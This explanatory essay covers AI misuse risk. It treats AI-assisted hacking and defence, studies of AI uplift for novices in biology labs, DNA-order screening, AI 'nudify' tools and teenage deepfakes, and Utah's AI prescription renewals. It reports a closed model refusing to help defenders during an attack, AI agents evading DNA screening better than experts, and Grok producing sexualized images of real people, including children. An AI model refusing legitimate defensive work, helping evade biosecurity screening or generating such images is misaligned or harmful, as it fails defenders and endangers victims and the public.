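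AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* says a government cyber centre is testing leading models in defending public bodies. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and AI-written bug reports can overwhelm the people who make the fixes. Repairs also have to be complete. Sperisen and colleagues saw one agent save time and money by building on access that a different model had gained earlier. An organisation that doesn't fully clean up after a break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper.

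Defenders need capable models for this, and restrictions meant for attackers can hinder defenders too. Forlini reports that when an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a closed model refused to help with the defence, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. One possible answer is to give verified defenders access.

### Policing and young offenders

Arrests come slowly. Police made their first arrest for the Kaikatsu attack almost 11 months after it happened and the second after about 18 months, even though the suspects lived in the same country as the victim. Police are much less likely to reach an attacker in another country. Suing is not much of a threat to a teenager either, since most could not pay the damages. Japan does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, so a court there could not convict a sixth-grader.

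Some police forces try to redirect young offenders before they commit more serious crimes. Britain's National Crime Agency runs Cyber Choices, which explains the law to teenagers getting involved in computer crime and shows them legal ways to use their skills. In the Netherlands, HackRight offers young first offenders training and coaching, sometimes with a security company. These programmes try to provide the norms and career prospects that a self-taught hacker may lack. It is hard to tell how well they work, because few people take part and many teenagers stop offending anyway.

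They also assume that the offender has a talent worth redirecting. That may be true of someone who came third in a security competition, but a teenager who only gave an agent a goal may have no interest in computers at all.

A simple warning might work better for such people. Years before AI agents, people with no skill could pay a website a few dollars to knock a target offline. In the first half of 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people who searched for these services that using them was illegal. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that growth in such attacks levelled off in Britain during the campaign but continued in the United States. Other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. An AI company could show a similar warning to a user who asks for help with a break-in, but someone running an open-weight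 model at home would not see it.

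## Making biological weapons

An AI agent can break into a company's network from a one-line instruction, but making a biological weapon requires somebody to work with living material in a laboratory. Publicly available scientific papers have described much of the biology for decades, yet very few attackers have used such weapons, and several who tried to make them failed. A chatbot might have helped them if they lacked information, but it is much less clear that it would have helped if they lacked laboratory skill or a team that worked well together.

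### Why written instructions were not enough

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known failure. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members and published a history of its weapons programmes in 2011. Aum had thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and its own laboratories, and a trained virologist led its biological work. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread bacteria or toxins in and around Tokyo, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. When members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building the cult owned in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell but did not fall ill. Scientists later found that the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines.

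The cult's chemists did better, as the sarin attack showed. Danzig and his colleagues partly blame the biological program's failures on the cult's rigid hierarchy, which got projects started quickly but discouraged members from assessing whether the weapons worked. A good adviser might have corrected some of the scientific mistakes, though the leaders might not have listened. The history is less reassuring than the list of failures suggests, because Aum kept going for years despite accidents and wasted money. Danzig and his colleagues compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette.

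Trained staff with government support have had similar trouble. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that received samples and detailed instructions for an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and they also had to adapt the process to their plant. They took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original.

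The instructions left out tacit knowledge. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise that one of their habits is essential to an experiment. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team splits up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a chatbot can offer only more written instructions, and that a beginner cannot tell which of them are wrong. Growing an agent is also just one stage in making a weapon, and each stage needs different skills. In a secret programme, precautions against discovery also make it harder for members to learn from each other.

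Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. About 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest kinds of misuse would not require it.

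The Soviet factory had to produce a weapon in quantity, so a small group may face fewer difficulties than it did. But students in a competition have teachers, legal supplies and no reason to hide. Neither example shows what a beginner could do alone with an AI system, so researchers have started running experiments to find out.

### Beginners in the laboratory

The largest experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also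 use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

The tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

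Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce this difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69 percent of the AI group managed, compared with 55 percent of the others. The AI group also grew them about six days sooner.

Participants with AI got further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have raised the chance of success modestly, left it unchanged or even lowered it, but it probably did not triple it.

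The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates the trial found, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five of them had ChatGPT as well as the internet.

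| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site: completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Active Site: grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Los Alamos: finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Los Alamos: finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The pilot could not show whether AI helped, because it had only ten people and staff at Los Alamos assisted anyone who got stuck. The team tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but it repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version in the final study seemed not to have this problem, although people complained that its long answers slowed the work.

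Both studies also suggest that basic laboratory work is easier than many people assumed. More than half of Active Site's internet group grew cells, a task that researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This supports Jia and colleagues on the simplest skills. The low completion rate for the core tasks supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that doing several such tasks in succession is far harder. The trial also left out some of the difficulties an attacker would face, since Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

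### Why AI helps more on a computer

AI makes a much bigger difference when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

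The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure for planning an experiment. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, which isn't quite right. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 percent of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

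One explanation for the gap is that tests on a computer don't include the physical work. A novice can copy a correct answer without understanding it, but must carry out a lab procedure by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the AI could not check their work visually.

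People also fail to get the best out of AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. But in Active Site's laboratory trial, participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The other explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which takes only analysis, and then assemble them by hand. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces but only 12 of them succeeded, so it looked as if nearly four in five had failed at the handwork.

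The notebooks, however, showed that many people had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method in their final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more careful in general, which would make the handwork look easier than it was for the rest. Still, part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill was the AI failing to answer a question it should have been able to answer.

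This matters for the dispute over tacit knowledge because bad advice is much easier to fix than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial might find a larger benefit, but a study of old conversations cannot show how much larger.

### What later models can do

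Results from trials of this kind are out of date by the time they are published. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped run the Active Site trial, notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial. It cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

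Most of the evidence on later models comes from tests without human participants. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many older tests have become too easy to be informative, and that recent models have improved mostly on difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real attacks. The UK AI Security Institute has also run its own laboratory studies, and Transformer quotes its conclusion that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". But that quote doesn't show how many would have succeeded without AI.

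In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic was not certain of either judgement. For the version on general sale, it kept the previous model's biology safeguards.

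Robots may eventually make the need for manual skill a less important safeguard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Another AI-controlled robot grew cells about as well as people do. With such a robot, a user could delegate physical work as well as planning, but the user would need access to the machine, and its owner could ask who the user was and what the work was for.

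### Amodei's estimate and the question of patience

Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 AI might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. In the Active Site trial, which took place at that time, the interval around the estimate for a typical laboratory task included a doubling but ended below a tripling.

The two figures may also measure different things. In the trials Anthropic had described by then, participants spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon and did no laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that one such trial had groups of only 8 to 10 people, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. AI helps a great deal with written tasks, so a result from planning probably overstates its effect on a whole attack.

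By January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the entire process. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that no adviser can do this for a person who has never worked in a laboratory. Later models make fewer errors, which has weakened her point about errors that beginners cannot recognise. Her point about teams is harder to test, because the trials had people work alone on separate tasks.

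Amodei's own best counter-argument was that disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work, and the trial suggests how much patience they would need. Participants received hourly pay, a bonus for completing the study and a ready-made laboratory. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and only 9 completed the core tasks. A lone attacker would have to persist through similar failures in secret and at their own expense.

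But AI may also reduce the patience required. The AI group in the trial got through more of the early steps, where a beginner without help might give up. Aum's members were extremely persistent, so the need for patience protects less against organised groups. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about what could happen over several years with millions of people having access.

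Even if AI made novices much more successful in the laboratory, the danger would not rise by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecast is only a judgement, but it makes sense if AI helps with only some of the steps in an attack.

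Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases do not prove that anyone wanted a weapon, but they show why a safeguard aimed only at beginners would be too narrow. A trained person who wants to do harm, as Bruce Ivins allegedly did, already has the practical skill and may gain more from AI than a beginner can.

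### Screening DNA orders

If AI makes the work easier, the most obvious chokepoint is the purchase of DNA, because an AI system can help with a design but the user still needs somebody to make it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which make it to the customer's design. Chan and colleagues describe this as the point where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

Screening software compares each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a good reason to want the material. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both. This restores some of the observation that a university or an employer would otherwise provide. It is also more selective than the old difficulty of biology, because it doesn't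 stop a student with a harmless project.

Whether screening gene synthesis orders works depends on how many companies do it well. Amodei cites a test by researchers at MIT in which 36 of 38 providers filled orders containing sequences from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. The researchers had told the FBI in advance and disguised the orders in simple ways. Some of the 36 may have checked the order, recognised the sequence and trusted the customer, but they still supplied the material.

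A few careless companies can undo the work of all the others. Suppose each of 38 providers independently refused a dangerous order nine times out of ten. Someone who tried them all would still have about a 98 percent chance of finding one that accepted. If the first provider to refuse warned all the others, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Sharing information about refusals could therefore matter more than further improving any one company's software.

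Chan and colleagues explain that screening software has largely checked whether an order resembles known dangerous sequences, but AI can design sequences that look different and do the same thing. In a test they report, every AI agent did better than the typical expert at getting designs past screening. The remedy is to also check what a sequence is likely to do, which is harder and may produce more false alarms for staff to investigate.

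### What the law requires

The United States has relied on voluntary guidance and conditions on federal funding. The health department first published screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House drew up a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. A funding condition gives companies a reason to screen, but it does not bind a company that sells only to private customers.

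When Amodei wrote in January 2026, no federal law required DNA synthesis providers to screen their orders. Gounder, an infectious disease doctor, still described gaps in the screening rules that September.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed rules that would require companies selling certain kinds of synthetic DNA to check both orders and customers. The rules are part of a planned Biotech Act and would become binding only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on them. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

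National laws also have limited reach because DNA is easy to send by post. A buyer refused by a British company can try a supplier in a country without such laws. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring importers to use companies that meet a common standard, although customs officers would struggle to enforce this for small parcels.

### Ways around the chokepoint

Some users no longer have to order DNA from a supplier every time, because they can buy a benchtop machine that makes it. The manufacturer could check the buyer and build screening into the machine, much as DJI built geofencing into its drones. But the machine might later pass to someone else, so a check at the first sale would not be enough.

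Other routes do not involve ordering DNA. Ivins allegedly took anthrax from his own laboratory, and Aum did not make its bacteria from synthetic DNA. Controls on who may hold dangerous organisms have to cover those routes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends stronger export controls, which can force a secret programme to combine poorly matched equipment from several suppliers. She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The prospect of a police search or an inspection has led programmes, including Aum's, to stop work, move equipment or destroy material.

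Amodei sees DNA screening as a supplement to guardrails on AI models. Anthropic runs a separate filter that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Earlier safeguards seem to have been weak, since about 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models. The newer filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and Amodei fears that competitors will leave them out to save money.

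## Fake sexual images and teenage users

Making a fake nude picture of a classmate now takes seconds, whereas making a biological weapon still takes months of laboratory work, even with an AI adviser. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by the American child-protection charity Thorn, reports that fake nudes used to take editing skill and hours of effort, and that the results were usually crude. "Nudify" services now turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude without any editing by the user.

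The difficulty of faking a sexual image used to protect schoolgirls, though nobody designed it to. Editing the picture took hours, which gave a bored or angry 14-year-old time to reconsider. One who could not edit pictures had to ask someone who could, and that person might refuse or tell a teacher. Now AI can finish the picture before the impulse passes. A 17-year-old boy quoted in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) said you can do it on the spot, "with no hurdles or anything you have to jump over."

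The difficulty of making fake images never protected people whose ex-partners passed around real intimate pictures of them, because forwarding a picture takes no skill. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit, 39 percent of American high school students had heard of intimate images of someone connected with their school, real or fake, being shared without consent. Only 15 percent had heard of a fake one, according to Marketplace's *Illicit, sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024). The skill barrier did protect people who had never taken such a picture, so they are the people who have lost protection.

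### How many teenagers make or appear in them

Estimates vary widely. Thorn ran surveys in 2024 and late 2025 and published the results in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology, ran one in autumn 2025. The highest figures come from a January 2025 survey of 557 teenagers, reported in Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026).

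| Survey date | Americans surveyed | Had made a fake | Were shown in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 1,200 aged 13–20 | 2% | 6% |
| January 2025 | 557 aged 13–17 | 55% (of themselves) | 36% (without consent) |
| Autumn 2025 | 1,314 aged 13–17 | 8% (including fictional characters) | about 5% (had seen one) |
| November–December 2025 | 657 aged 13–17 | 2% | 4% |

Steel's figures are probably far too high for teenagers in general. Parents could read the questions before deciding whether to consent, and only 967 of the 9,098 who saw the form agreed. Of the 936 teenagers who then started, 264 were outside the age range, which suggests the panel did not reliably reach the intended people. Steel accepts that families who agreed may differ from those who refused.

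The low figures are unreliable too. If one respondent in 50 ticks "yes" as a joke or by mistake, a survey will report 2 percent even if nobody has made a fake. But teenagers who have made one have good reason to deny it, and victims may never find out. If 2 percent is right, a school with 1,000 pupils has about 20 who have made such images.

UNICEF's estimate comes from household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries, not from volunteers on online panels. UNICEF describes the surveys as nationally representative. According to UNICEF USA, at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year, and in some countries the rate was one in 25. That rate is close to Thorn's latest figure for American teenagers, although Thorn asked whether it had ever happened rather than only in the past year.

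The American surveys show no clear rise. CDT's figure fell from 15 percent in the 2023–24 school year to 12 percent in its next report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). Thorn's figure for teenage victims fell from 6 to 4 percent. Both changes are small, and all these surveys came before such a function appeared inside one of the world's biggest social networks.

### Who makes them and why

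Thorn's 2024 survey asked 24 people who had made fake sexual images about their motives. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge for bullying, an 18-year-old woman had been dared to do it, and a 15-year-old boy was curious. An 18-year-old man wrote that he "wasn't thinking straight". Most had depicted women or girls. About a third had made images of minors, and 65 percent had shown their images to somebody, but these percentages are very rough because the sample was so small.

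None of them needed to know anything about AI. Seventy-one percent had found the tools through social media and 53 percent through search engines, and 70 percent had downloaded one from their phone's app store.

Boys seem to make fake sexual images more often than girls do. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11 percent of boys and 4 percent of girls had made AI sexual content of some kind. Thorn's latest survey found the reverse, 1 percent of boys and 3 percent of girls, but those percentages represent only about a dozen people.

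Hours of tedious work would have discouraged people from acting on most of these motives. A dare is soon over, and curiosity about a classmate rarely lasts long enough for someone to learn photo editing, though a desire for revenge can last longer. Steel also found that most use looked like experimentation rather than habit.

The consequences for victims last much longer. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey turned the social media photographs of more than 30 girls into fake nudes. Common Sense Media reports that the school temporarily suspended only one boy, and that girls described the humiliation of still attending classes with the boys responsible.

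### Grok in January 2026

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. According to Techdirt, Grok produced pictures of people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down. Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini. After the press pointed out that some of the images might be illegal, he said that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences".

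Users no longer had to look for a disreputable website, because the function came with an account they already had. Much of the image-making also happened in public. Being watched normally restrains people, but here the audience encouraged them, and the network's owner seemed to find it funny. A teenager watching could reasonably have concluded that this was normal.

But a mainstream company can also change its product for everybody at once, as DJI did with its drones. In January xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. xAI also has records of what users asked for. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them to the national clearing house for such material.

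Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has begun to sue users who it says got around its blocks. The suits against users will hardly worry teenagers, most of whom have too little money or property to pay damages.

### Why punishment deters teenagers poorly

American federal law makes it a crime to produce or distribute pornographic AI images of anyone under 18, with no exception for makers who are minors. In Thorn's 2024 survey of young people, 80 percent thought it was illegal for a minor to make a fake nude of another minor. Ignorance of the law can therefore explain only part of the problem, though the remaining fifth is still a lot of people.

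In Common Sense Media's survey, 23 percent of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". A teenager who believes that may not realize that making a fake sexual picture as a joke can be a serious crime.

Even teenagers who know the law will be deterred only if they think about it before acting. A threat of prosecution, unlike a graduated driving licence, relies on foresight, which many teenagers lack. The chance of getting caught is also low if the maker keeps the picture private, as 27 percent of makers in Thorn's survey said they had.

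Prosecutors are often reluctant to charge children, and Steel notes that they use their discretion to allow education or school discipline instead. This is humane, since these laws were written mainly with adult abusers in mind and a conviction could ruin a young person's life, but it also makes the threat of prosecution less credible.

### Criminal offences

New criminal laws punish users who make or share fakes. At least half the US states passed laws on realistic AI fakes in 2025, though not all concern sexual images, according to PBS News' *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*. Prosecutors have charged students in Florida and Pennsylvania. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it.

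Associated Press' *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025) describes what is believed to be the first prosecution under a new Louisiana law, after fake nudes spread through a middle school in autumn 2025. Two boys were charged, but the school had already expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the pictures. Such cases show that prosecutors can use these laws, but they aren't evidence that other teenagers make fewer images as a result.

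### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, mainly targets the spread of intimate images. Online platforms must remove such an image, real or fake, and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. If a platform fails to do so, victims can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026) explains. In May 2026 the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

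Forty-eight hours is quick for a large company, but a picture can reach everyone in a school in a morning. Common Sense Media asked teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, how it spread. The most common answers were disappearing social media posts (55 percent) and private group chats (48 percent). A post that disappears after a day is gone before the deadline, but classmates may have saved it.

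The victim must also know about the picture and ask for its removal. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 57 percent of people who had never been victims said they would report the person responsible to the platform. Of the 82 victims surveyed, 35 percent did. The act should help most with pictures that would otherwise stay on a public website for years. The warning letters show that the FTC is watching, but not whether fewer images circulate.

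### Banning the tools

Banning the tools comes closest to making these images hard to create again, because a ban does not depend on a teenager's judgement. Minnesota's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

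xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. A district judge refused to suspend the law, partly because the company had waited nearly three months after its passage. On 2 October a federal appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law had been in force for two months, too short a time to measure any effect.

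The writer Mike Masnick calls nudify apps bad and says people should shun their users, but he argues at Techdirt that Minnesota's law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A narrower ban on services that exist only to undress people in images would block hardly any legitimate use. It would not cover general image software, though, and the Grok episode showed that a general product can do the same harm.

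The British government said in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudification tools, and EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to add a prohibition to the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. San Francisco used the courts instead, and its city attorney announced in June 2025, in a statement cited in a Stanford HAI policy brief, that the office had shut down ten nudification websites. Such websites can reopen elsewhere under new names, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

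A ban may still be worth having even if some people get around it. A determined adult will find another tool, but a 15-year-old acting on a dare may give up after ten minutes of searching. Partial obstacles should therefore work better against teenagers than against a group prepared to spend years on a biological weapon.

### App stores, payments and age checks

The same reasoning supports controls at app stores, which also act on the tool. Apple and Google run the stores on almost every American phone, so removing an app from both would make it harder for most teenagers to get. If Thorn's 24 makers are typical, this would affect about 70 percent of makers. The rest of the 24 had not needed to download anything, so search engines and advertisers would have to act as well.

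Payment controls could also limit access. Many younger teenagers don't have their own bank card, and parents may ask about a charge on theirs. Card companies could also refuse to serve these sites. No one knows how much store or payment controls would reduce the number of images, because some users would switch to free websites.

Age checks act on the user, and the common version hardly works. In Thorn's late 2025 survey, 47 percent of 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 had used an app or website before they were old enough. Of those, 63 percent had lied about their age, and 19 percent had got a parent, older friend or sibling to help. Only 4 percent had used somebody else's photo ID, but that may be because few sites asked for one.

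Steel doubts that age limits will succeed without education, because many nudify tools come from developers who operate on the edge of the law. These developers have little reason to turn customers away. Age checks also leave the tools available to adults, whose victims include children. They make more sense for a general image generator, which has many legitimate adult users, than for a nudify service, which should not exist at all.

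### What schools do

Schools can influence the pupils who use these tools and, if they move quickly, limit how far the images spread, but many mostly punish. In CDT's survey for 2023–24, 71 percent of teachers said that pupils caught sharing sexual deepfakes at their school were referred to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days, according to K-12 Dive. In CDT's 2025 survey, also reported by K-12 Dive, fewer than a quarter of the 806 teachers said their school had issued a policy on such images. So some pupils probably face severe penalties under rules that nobody explained to them.

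Experts quoted by Education Week (2026) say that more effort has gone into punishing offenders than into prevention and help for victims. Steel recommends starting lessons before the age of 13, because 13-year-olds in the survey used the tools as much as 17-year-olds did. That inference is sensible, but the survey finding is not evidence that lessons work.

A school also cannot stop a picture from spreading if nobody tells the staff, and expelling the victim is unlikely to make students more willing to tell them. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 42 percent of people who had not been victims expected to report the person responsible to their school, but only 23 percent of victims had done so. Among teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen AI sexual content, 13 percent said they would be comfortable talking to a teacher or school counsellor about it.

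## Doctors, therapists and lawyers who can refuse or report

A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate no longer has to find someone who can edit pictures. For some other acts, the law requires a helper. A patient who wants more blood-pressure tablets, for example, needs a prescriber's signature. Americans can legally sue without a lawyer, but few could write a convincing complaint by themselves.

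Doctors, therapists and lawyers screen their clients by asking questions, refusing some requests and occasionally telling the authorities. Their long training doesn't filter out clients with bad intentions, because a person who wants tablets or a lawsuit never has to acquire the skill. A doctor who helps a patient do harm can also lose their licence. If an AI system takes over the professional's work, the screening is lost unless somebody else does it.

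### What a prescriber checks

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that even when a patient already has a diagnosis, each refill of a long-term drug requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. The American College of Physicians adds that a doctor may discover through a refill request that an illness is getting worse.

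Prescribers also have to judge the person asking. Some patients sell their tablets or get the same drug from several doctors. Some antidepressants are dangerous in overdose, so a doctor worried about a patient may prescribe a week's supply instead of three months'.

Many renewals get much less attention than this. Clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions, according to Doctronic, a company that wants AI to handle renewals. Doctronic has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is still fairer to compare AI with an ordinary busy clinic than with the board's description of careful practice.

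### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In January 2026 it began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

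The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the procedure. It is titled a draft, but both sides signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the names and searches a prescription database for a more recent dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a refill for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any time.

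The authority delegated to the AI is narrow. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it may renew only about 190 common medicines, none of them controlled substances or injections. Two drugs have since come off the list: flecainide, a heart medicine that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

The drug list partly replaces judging the patient with judging the medicine. Nobody needs to work out whether a patient will sell his tablets if there is hardly any market for them. The list protects less well against overdose, because it includes antidepressants, and a patient who means to take them all at once can give reassuring answers to a questionnaire. He might also deceive a doctor, but a doctor who has known him for years has a better chance of noticing.

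The original plan was to reduce human review in stages. A doctor would check refills for the first 250 patients before the refills went to a pharmacy, and refills for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Doctors would then check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. The state later tightened the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 refills before it can move to the next stage, and the state must approve the move.

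That is still a small number for detecting rare harm. A system that seriously injured one patient in 100 would have about an 8 percent chance of completing 250 refills without injuring anyone. Comparing its decisions with a doctor's gives quicker results, because disagreements are much more common than injuries.

### Results of the first five months

The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91 percent of the time. A second doctor looked at the others. At these rates, 1,000 requests would turn out as follows:

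| The AI's decision | The doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor would approve on the information given | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

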